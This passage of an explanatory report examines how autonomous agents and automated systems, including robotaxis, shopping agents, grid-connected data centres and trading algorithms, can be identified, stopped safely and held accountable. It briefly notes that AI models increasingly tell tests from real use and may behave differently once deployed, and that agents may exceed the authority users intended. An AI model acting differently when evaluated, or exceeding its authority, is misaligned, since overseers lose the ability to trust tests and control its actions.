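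Some developers fear that other drivers would take advantage of labelled cars. In 2016 Volvo planned to leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked for that reason. Suppose a driver gains 1 unit of convenience by pushing in front of a car that yields, and loses 200 units if the car doesn't yield. Pushing in is worthwhile only if the other car yields more than 99.5% of the time (200 ÷ 201). If human drivers yield 98% of the time and automated cars 99.9%, pushing in is worthwhile when a turquoise lamp identifies the other car as automated, but not when its type is unknown. Pushing in also endangers whoever is behind the automated car when it brakes.

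A lamp that marks a car as self-driving could also invite harassment. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco set fire to an empty Waymo robotaxi. A lamp would have made little difference in that case, because the sensors on the roof already make Waymo's cars easy to recognise. A lamp matters more on a privately owned car that otherwise looks like any other.

The case for a lamp seems stronger when someone sits in the driving seat, because that person's presence misleads others about who is driving. Countries that adopt different rules could estimate how many drivers would exploit the lamp by comparing how often people cut in front of the same car model with the lamp on and off.

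### Joining a team of air traffic controllers

People who work together every day can anticipate one another without lamps or formal signals. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed controllers in two British operations rooms and interviewed them about their work. The controllers work in *watches*, teams that regularly share shifts.

A controller working with an experienced colleague whose style she knows may leave some arrangements unspoken and use shortcuts that get aircraft through faster and save fuel. She states her intentions and works more formally when the colleague is new. She then relies on what the researchers call institutional trust, her confidence in the training and checks that qualified the newcomer.

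Controllers are also selective about trusting their tools. They learn the unusual cases in which a tool is unreliable, compare it with other tools when in doubt, and follow their training never to base a decision on tools alone.

The researchers conclude that controllers will need to judge an agent's reliability in real time, with an interface designed to help them. They consider having the agent either control traffic under a controller's supervision or only make recommendations. Supervision could erode the controller's skills, and British controllers must already handle traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Procter and Rouncefield didn't observe anyone working with an agent, so they infer these implications from how controllers treat people and existing tools.

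The findings suggest a limit to what an examination can achieve. An agent that passed the NATS trainee course would have earned something like institutional trust, but its colleagues would still have to learn its habits. A software update could change those habits overnight without changing the agent's name or its place on the watch. Its developers should tell controllers what has changed, and controllers should probably return to the more formal style until they have seen the new version at work.

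### Proving which agent is calling

Websites receive requests from unknown senders. Browsers and crawlers normally identify themselves with a line of text called a *user-agent string*, which anyone can copy or change.

Signed web requests are harder to fake. An agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one at a known web address. The agent signs each request with the other key, which stays secret. The signature covers details such as the site the agent is visiting and an expiry time. The site checks the signature against the published key and rejects requests that have been altered or have expired. The IETF standardised the underlying method in 2024 as RFC 9421 and has since set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to adapt it for automated programs.

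A valid signature on a request shows which operator sent it, but not who the customer is or whether the agent is safe. An unsigned request could come from a person or an undeclared agent.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader set of tools, including *identity binding*, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for them. The link needn't be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

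An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent, which works for a particular user and has its own history and tools. The ID distinguishes between copies of the same model, which can behave differently. It could also link an agent to any helpers it creates, so that splitting a harmful task among them wouldn't hide who began it. It could carry certificates too, for instance about how much autonomy the user has authorised.

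Certificates need checking too. Chan and colleagues recount that the company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without any checks, and that one analysis found sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

The *agent channel*, a separate entrance for agents' traffic, is the most useful measure for unequipped parties. If agents malfunctioned at the freight port, the port could close their channel while the clerks kept booking. A service could encourage agents to use the channel by allowing more requests there than through the pages meant for people. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that this might need to happen soon, before agents became good at using human interfaces. Agents from Perplexity and Meta now shop through ordinary web pages, so the incentive may already be weaker.

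Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an ID scheme that 25 specialists designed at a workshop in August 2026. An agent's user registers with an independent registry, which issues an identifier that works like a licence plate. The identifier reveals little by itself, but someone the agent has harmed can ask the registry to trace it. A website could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask for more, such as proof that the agent may transfer a large sum. Sensitive records would stay with a neutral third party, which would release them only through a legal process.

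The scheme is voluntary, so unless websites refuse unregistered agents, it would do little about criminals who never register. It also has to work for agents that can split, merge or exist for only 20 milliseconds.

### The undeclared shopping agent

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity began with an agent that wasn't identified as one. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the Comet browser's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify Comet's assistant and block it.

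The Comet browser runs on the customer's computer. When she asks its assistant to find a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the browser contacts Amazon.

The main ruling so far depended on that design. In March 2026 a trial judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site, but an appeals court paused the order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August. The federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The appeals court held that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers and the assistant was her tool. It expressly declined to set general rules for AI agents and left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

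Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that site owners had lost the ability to set terms for powerful and possibly destructive agents. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry group supported the request because it thought the ruling left unclear when an operator is responsible for its agent. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

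Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. On 1 December the trial judge dismissed part of it but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling didn't settle whether a shopping agent has to identify itself.

Whose computer sends the request matters under the anti-hacking law, but it matters much less to other people who use the service. A thousand mistaken orders would cause a warehouse the same trouble whether they came from customers' laptops or from Perplexity's servers.

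### Accountability without a veto

A site that can recognise agents can also exclude them for reasons unrelated to anyone's safety. In September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon objects to Muse because it doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Stored login details could put customers at risk, but bypassing the personalised parts of the pages mostly affects Amazon's business.

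The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes giving sites this power. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), EFF, Mozilla and others argue that the anti-hacking law shouldn't let companies veto how people use public pages, and that such a veto would harm competition. Mozilla has its own interest in the result because it makes a browser, but the concern is reasonable. A store with its own shopping assistant could turn away every rival assistant, and a researcher whose software had to announce itself might see different prices from those ordinary customers see. Someone with a disability who relies on an agent to use a website could lose access to it.

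Identifying agents also creates records. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can deter whistleblowers, and that leaked logs could help attackers find valuable targets and sites where they might trap an agent. If every site saw the same identifier, companies could combine their records of one person's shopping, medical appointments and reading.

Disclosure, like permission, should depend on what the agent does. An agent that only reads public pages at a modest rate shouldn't have to reveal its user. Before an agent places an order or changes a record, it should declare that it is an agent, name its operator and carry an identifier that an independent registry can trace. The user's name can stay confidential unless someone shows evidence of harm. Sites that receive this information should have to show that load, security or errors justify excluding an agent, and should have to apply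 the same limits to their own agents.

Amazon would object to that last condition. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The argument is fair for a restaurant, since the customer can eat elsewhere, but it is weaker for a very large store and weaker still for a benefits office, where a claimant has no alternative.

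The freight port can ask more of its five forwarding firms. It could give each agent its own login and show the dispatcher every planned change a few minutes before it takes effect. She could then block a bay with a command that every agent must obey and confirm. If an agent didn't confirm, she would know before sending anyone in. *Building Safer and Interoperable AI Systems*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, suggests a controlled vocabulary for exchanges between agents, because ordinary language is ambiguous. That would help at the port too, since "hold bay 9 until 02:40" is much harder to misread than "keep bay 9 clear for now".

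## Stopping without endangering others

The freight port's dispatcher can order an agent to leave a bay alone, but an agent may also stop without an order because it has failed, lost its connection or left its operational domain. An agent's *fallback* is what it does in these cases.

An agent can stop at once, as when a car brakes to a halt in its lane. It can continue in a reduced mode, such as by driving slowly to the next lay-by, or by keeping its existing bookings and making no new ones. An aircraft always needs a reduced mode in flight because it can't simply stop. Or the agent can hand over to a person, which works only if someone is available, understands the situation and has time to act.

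Stopping at once is the simplest fallback to build and often the safest for the agent, but it can endanger other people. A stationary robotaxi can't run anyone over, and if it is empty, it has no passengers who could be hurt. But a driver travelling at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs nearly 100 metres to stop, and so could hit a robotaxi that has halted 60 metres beyond a blind bend.

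### What counts as a safe stop

FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines this common engineering term as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. The definition covers stops of very different quality. iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1:2024*, a summary of an international standard, distinguishes stopping in a traffic lane from stopping on the shoulder.

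The UN's driverless-car rules, Regulation No. 185, set out when a car must reach a *mitigated risk condition*, but not how or where. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking spot.

Some freedom over where a car stops is sensible, since a car with a burst tyre on a bridge can't reach a parking spot. It is harder to decide whether limitations in the car's own software can excuse a worse stop. Stanford CIS (2022), from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, distinguishes an *attainable* condition, the best the car can reach given all its limitations, from an *expected* one, which makes no allowance for limitations in the driving software. If the shoulder is clear and the engine works,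 but the software can't recognise shoulders, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane and the expected one is a stop on the shoulder. An attainable standard would give a manufacturer with worse software an easier test, so the expected standard protects other road users better.

An unsafe stop could also go unreported. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft regulation didn't require a report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place.

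### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

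The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts stops, including repeat stops by the same car, because Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the Bay Area fleet at a little over 800. The Voice of San Francisco also describes almost 1,600 "stoppages". KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes.

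Stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of the cars. The dark signals had also jammed ordinary traffic, and police were directing cars at junctions, so Waymo didn't cause all of the congestion.

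Waymo told the city's supervisors in March that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, KQED reports. Such a team can be large enough on a normal day but too small in a power cut, when many cars need help at once for the same reason. Suppose each car normally needs half a minute of help an hour, which keeps 25 operators busy. If the 800 cars in one city suddenly need four minutes an hour each, the fleet needs 72 operators, and the queue starts to grow.

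Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor handling of the request queue may have made the delays worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have needed to free one car before another could move. Smith notes that remote help would have been impossible if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks, though evidently some requests got through.

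Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. It says it has also improved staffing during major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic and wouldn't commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices. A California law now requires a person to answer the emergency hotline within 30 seconds.

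Fewer requests for confirmation should mean fewer stalled cars. But Waymo introduced those checks as a precaution, so a regulator should also find out whether the cars make more mistakes at dark junctions with fewer of them. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

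### Wuhan, Austin and the ambulance problem

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan, China. They stopped all at once, whereas the San Francisco cars had stalled one by one as they reached dark signals. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure, police say*. Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

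Police said nobody was hurt and passengers could get out safely. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stationary cars, and *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (CarExpert, 2026) cites at least three related accidents. *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops. If so, each car may have carried out its fallback as designed. China then suspended new robotaxi licences.

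An agent's situation can also get worse after it stops. About a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in crowds and traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some waited so long that their batteries ran down. Tow trucks had to remove several of the cars.

In March 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance trying to reach the scene. In July, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told developers in a letter that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. It said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases and called a car's inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". Human drivers who obstruct an ambulance face fines or even jail, but Axios' *Feds to Waymo* (2026) notes that it isn't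 clear what penalty a company would face.

Draft British guidance on the UN rules would require a strategy for obeying instructions from police and similar officials, including instructions to move out of the way. A manufacturer could rely on a remote operator or let the officer drive the car, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). After what happened in San Francisco, a manufacturer that relies on remote operators should have to show that one will answer during a citywide emergency.

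### Germany's 50.2-hertz problem

Power grids have had a similar problem with much simpler machines. Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when power stations and solar panels supply more than people use, and falls when they supply less. German rules from the mid-2000s required solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, to switch off at 50.2 hertz.

Switching off at 50.2 hertz was reasonable for one rooftop solar inverter, because a high frequency means there is too much power. But by 2011 Germany had many gigawatts of solar capacity with the same setting, while the continental grid kept only about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve to cover a sudden loss. On a sunny day, a small surplus could have pushed the frequency to that level and switched off all these inverters at once. The resulting shortage could have exceeded the reserve and caused blackouts.

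Germany replaced the single threshold with a gradual response. New inverters reduce their output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2 and disconnect only at 51.5 hertz. At 50.3 hertz, a new inverter reduces its output by 4%, whereas an old one would have disconnected. A 2012 regulation also required grid operators to have hundreds of thousands of existing installations modified, which was much harder than choosing a better setting at the start.

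### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

In Virginia, electricity users disconnected together on the evening of 10 July 2024, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, the body that sets North American grid reliability standards. A surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches at both ends disconnected the line and repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves. This one didn't, so the attempts produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds but cut the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal.

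When grid voltage dips, a data centre's batteries normally take over briefly, and the computers then return to grid power. Many of the Virginia sites also counted the dips, and typically three within a minute made a site switch to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and the grid lost about 1,260 megawatts of demand at that point. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres, and the grid company's own equipment disconnected none of it.

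Each data centre's fallback kept its computers running but left the grid with too much power, and grid operators had to lower the voltage. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 sites were involved. NERC's findings are less alarming than that title, since neither voltage nor frequency reached a dangerous level, but NERC warned that the risk would grow with the data centre industry.

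A larger disconnection occurred two years later. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion, the local utility.

| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | Failed surge protection | Wire pulled out of its fitting |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Peak frequency (normally 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
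| Return to the grid | After hours | Within 30 minutes |

In 2026 the demand disappeared in two waves. The first data centres to disconnect stopped safely, but losing their 2,970 megawatts of demand raised the voltage on the grid. About a minute later, the high voltage made others disconnect, removing another 1,099 megawatts. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the net loss.)

The remedy is a *ride-through* requirement, a rule that equipment must stay connected during brief disturbances of a stated depth and length. In a PJM account of the event, the chair of its operating committee says the data centres "are disconnecting too early". PJM had agreed voluntary ride-through guidelines for solar and wind inverters in 2019, after they too disconnected during minor disturbances.

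Binding rules for data centres are not yet in place. On 16 July 2026, six days before the second event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by the end of the year. These will cover connection requirements and the technical data planners need. Minimum ride-through requirements should follow in 2027, about three years after the first Virginia event.

### What halted software leaves behind

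A software agent can also cause problems for other people when it stops. Suppose a port agent is moving the record of a container of chemicals from bay 4 to bay 9. It deletes the old entry and halts before adding the new one, so the system no longer lists the container, and the ground crew may walk into a bay of chemicals that looks empty on screen. Another agent orders 40 refrigerated containers and halts before confirming the date, so the supplier holds them back from other customers. A third reserves a crane slot while it compares prices, then halts without releasing the slot.

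*Rollback* solves the first problem. The database treats the deletion and the new entry as one transaction and keeps enough information to undo it. If the agent stops halfway, the database restores the old entry, and no other user sees the container missing. But rollback can't unsend an email or move a container back to its old bay. Undoing the effects of those steps takes a new action, such as cancelling the order for the 40 containers, and someone other than the halted agent must have the information and authority to take it.

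*Repeatable operations* let an agent resend a request after a restart without duplicating its effect. An agent that loses its connection often can't tell whether its last request arrived. Resending "book one more crane slot" may book two slots, whereas "give container 31 the 15:00 slot" has the same result however often the agent sends it. Another method is to number every request, so that the receiving system can ignore any it has already handled.

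A *time-limited hold* expires unless the agent keeps renewing it. If holds last too long, other people wait needlessly. If they are too short, an agent that is slow but still running may lose its slot and then try to use it after someone else has booked it. The booking system should therefore check that a hold is still valid when the agent tries to use it.

### Five agents halt in the same minute

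Suppose the port's crane makes 30 moves an hour and each of the five agents has reserved 4 of the next 30 slots. If one agent halts, the dispatcher can probably work around its 4 unusable slots. But if all five agents use the same AI model and its provider has an outage, 20 of the 30 slots are stuck and trucks fill the yard. If holds expire after ten minutes, only the first five slots are at risk, and the crane loses only the three or four of them that the agents had reserved.

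Handing the work to people would fail much as Waymo's remote assistance did. The agents normally send 100 requests a minute and the clerks send 30. Even if only a tenth of the agents' requests matter, taking those on would raise the clerks' workload by a third. The port and the forwarders should agree beforehand which bookings can wait, and the forwarders should keep enough people on call to handle the rest.

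Stopping an agent can also create physical danger. For example, an agent might be stopped after moving chemicals into a food bay for what should have been ten minutes while it cleared the right bay. Correcting a database would not move the chemicals, so the port should forbid any temporary arrangement that would be unsafe if it lasted all night.

Restarting also needs care, because the agents may return with a backlog of requests. If they return after half an hour and each sends the 600 requests it has missed, the system will receive 3,000 requests, but it can handle only 90 a minute beyond the clerks' own. Clearing the backlog would take about 33 minutes, even if the agents sent nothing new. NERC recommends that grid operators agree with large users on how quickly those users may reconnect. The port could similarly bring the agents back one at a time, and it could also make them discard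 requests that no longer matter.

An agent's stopped state must therefore be safe for those still working, for as long as the stop may last, even if every copy stops at once. To test this, the port could simulate cutting off one agent and then all five, at random moments and in the middle of changes, and record what the clerks, dispatcher and ground crew have to deal with. The forwarders should also disclose what their agents share, such as a model, a cloud provider, a support team or a shutdown threshold.

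A strict version of this requirement could discourage agents from stopping when they should. A malfunctioning agent that keeps working until it has tidied up may do more damage than one that leaves a slot reserved, and an operator whose agent has been hacked needs to cut it off immediately. The agent should therefore always keep its unfinished commitments few, short and visible to others, so that someone can stop it at any moment without first checking what it is doing.

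## Acting faster than people can respond

The ability to stop an agent at any moment helps only if somebody uses it soon enough. *Response time* is how long other people need to notice what an agent is doing, decide what to do about it and intervene. The agent keeps working in the meantime, so

actions before a halt = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

If an agent takes 20 actions a second and its operators need five minutes to halt it, it will complete 6,000 actions before it stops. If they can tolerate only 50, they must either limit it to 10 actions a minute or keep its speed and halt it within 2.5 seconds. An automatic monitor might respond that quickly, but a human team could not.

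The harm also depends on how much damage each action does and how much of it people can undo. Suppose the 6,000 actions are mistaken bookings that each cost $40 if they stand, and clerks can cancel 95% of them. The remaining 300 cost $12,000. If the clerks start later, when half the trucks have left, 3,000 bookings stand and the cost is $120,000. A slower response increases the harm both because the agent takes more actions and because people can reverse fewer of them.

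Some actions are so dangerous that each one needs a check before it happens, however low the rate limit. A single order to swing a container over a lane where people are working could kill someone.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling amid news of the European debt crisis when they dropped another 5% to 6% in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

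At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its software aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, in which the company combined manual trading with software that considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

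The volume target created a feedback loop. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the software sells 1,800 in the next. If other traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume doubles, the software sells 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived. On 6 May the other traders were high-frequency firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, or about 1,900 a second, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds, and the buy orders waiting in the market shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.

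At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real, whether exchanges might cancel trades, and how much the firm could lose. A significant number then withdrew from the market. Some traded by hand, but they had to concentrate on a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price were filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that dealers posted to satisfy a rule and never expected anyone to use. A few shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000.

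Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Many came from ordinary investors, including people who had left standing instructions to sell if a share fell. Few of them could have noticed the crash and cancelled an instruction in time. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled all of these 20,000-plus trades, but a sale at 55% below the 2:40 price would have stood.

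The cause of the crash is still disputed. The regulators' staff emphasised the interaction between the selling software and other automated traders. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash, because they traded much as they had on the previous three days. Both accounts could be right, because a trader can follow its usual strategy and still make a crash worse when another program responds to the resulting volume by selling faster.

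### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In the flash crash, several firms' programs reacted to one another, but the fault at Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lay within one firm. The SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes what happened.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new software for sending orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned the old code on. The old code divided each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when these added up to the full amount. But Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the code. On 1 August the eighth server started sending orders and kept sending them because it could not detect when a customer's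 order had been filled.

Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It traded 397 million shares in 154 companies and lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the response time went to finding the fault and stopping it. The fault was hard to trace because the shares had gone into an account that also held trades from other sources. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and its engineers searched for the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old code too.

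From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails naming the old code, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when volume was high. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

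The share prices of 37 companies moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule.

### What the trading rules protect

The SEC had adopted that rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed a preset financial limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) also puts the financial limits under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer whose software malfunctions can't raise its own limit. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls each year.

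Pre-trade limits are powerful because they don't depend on anyone's response time, but they have to cover the right part of the system. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked. They hadn't considered the effects of a failure in the order-sending software downstream of those controls.

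Weak controls are still common enough that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists them in its guidance, *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set limits too high to be useful, exempt certain types of order, or rely on a supplier's tool without understanding it. For some purposes, FINRA recommends "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright. Staff can release "soft" blocks, but FINRA wants them to record their reasons and a supervisor to check those reasons separately.

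The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, require firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, but at Knight's rate, about 7,400 trades would still have gone through in that time. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat before it switches off until a designated employee restarts it. That limit suits a fault like Knight's, in which the individual orders looked normal and the repetition caused the damage.

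According to SIFMA's *Flash Crash Anniversary* (2020), US exchanges now prevent trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5%, 10%, 20% or wider, depending on the share. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The SEC also ended stub quotes by requiring dealers to keep their quotes reasonably close to the going price.

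A few exchanges deliberately delay orders. The US exchange IEX, for example, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond.

| Measure | When it acts | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Before an order leaves the broker | The broker, its trading partners and the wider market |
| Testing | Before an algorithm goes into use | Everyone, against faults the tests can reveal |
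| Kill function | After someone decides to use it | The firm and anyone still exposed to its orders |
| Price bands and halts | During a sudden price move | Investors whose orders are already waiting |
| Deliberate delay | On each incoming order | Slower traders, against faster ones |

### Do halts and delays work?

The five-second trading pause during the 2010 Flash Crash is the best-known success. CFTC and SEC staff concluded that a halt can give people time to reassess their strategies and give algorithms time to reset. But we can't know whether the price would have recovered without the pause. Five seconds is also hardly enough time for a person to telephone a colleague, though software can recalculate in that time. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if important news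 broke.

Halting one market can make connected markets worse. When the pound plunged in October 2016, pauses in CME futures trading may have amplified the fall, according to a Bank of England finding reported in The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. One plausible reason is that traders elsewhere relied on the futures price and became less willing to buy without it.

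Something similar may have happened on 24 August 2015. The SEC's research note, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), describes how E-Mini futures fell to their 5% limit before the stock market opened. They couldn't trade any lower, so they became a poorer guide to what shares were worth. Exchanges then halted trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times that day. A fund is hard to price when some of the shares it holds have stopped trading.

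Halts therefore seem most useful when they stop connected markets together and last long enough for whoever has to make the next decision. The IEX delay instead gives the exchange time to update certain orders before faster traders can exploit an old price, which can protect a pension fund from a high-frequency firm. The delay is too short for a person to think, so its record is poor evidence about delays of minutes or hours.

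### AI agents under the trading rules

US and European regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI in trading. FINRA's 2026 oversight report defines AI agents as programs that complete tasks autonomously for a user, and warns that they may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, or reach decisions in ways that are hard to trace. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms are exploring agents that devise trading strategies and place orders with varying degrees of human oversight.

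In February, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance for national supervisors on pre-trade controls, testing, governance, outsourced trading software and AI. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that ESMA considers a trade algorithmic if a computer sets any one of the order's parameters, even when people intervene. A trade isn't algorithmic if computers only route the order or process the completed trade. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules by having an employee confirm orders that software has written.

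Pre-trade limits should work well for AI agents too, because a broker can reject a $50 million order from an account with a $2 million limit without knowing why the agent sent it. Testing may work less well. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. An agent that behaves well on a simulated exchange might behave differently on a real one, so the limits have to stay in place after it passes its tests.

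### When the response takes weeks

Fixing a flaw in an old computer system takes much longer than stopping a trade. Someone has to report the flaw, the software's maker has to write and test a patch, and each owner has to install it, perhaps during a shutdown planned months ahead. Attackers who know about the flaw can exploit it until the patch is installed. Releasing the patch can also help other attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

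AI has greatly shortened the first two steps. In August 2025 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. A 2021 US government directive normally gave federal agencies two weeks, almost 450 times as long, to deal with recent flaws that attackers were already using. That was the deadline for urgent cases at organisations with technical staff. The contest repairs, however, didn't have to be compatible with thirty years of customised equipment.

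Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 malicious groups, some associated with states, were also using AI tools to assist cyber operations, according to AI companies' security analyses. This doesn't establish how many more break-ins result, but attackers' use of AI makes a long wait for a repair more dangerous.

Finding flaws faster can also overwhelm the people who fix them. Suppose a small team maintains the software in several ports and can fix 10 flaws a month. If researchers with AI agents start reporting 40 a month, 360 will be waiting after a year. The average wait will keep growing even if the team works as hard as before, and the backlog may include a dangerous flaw.

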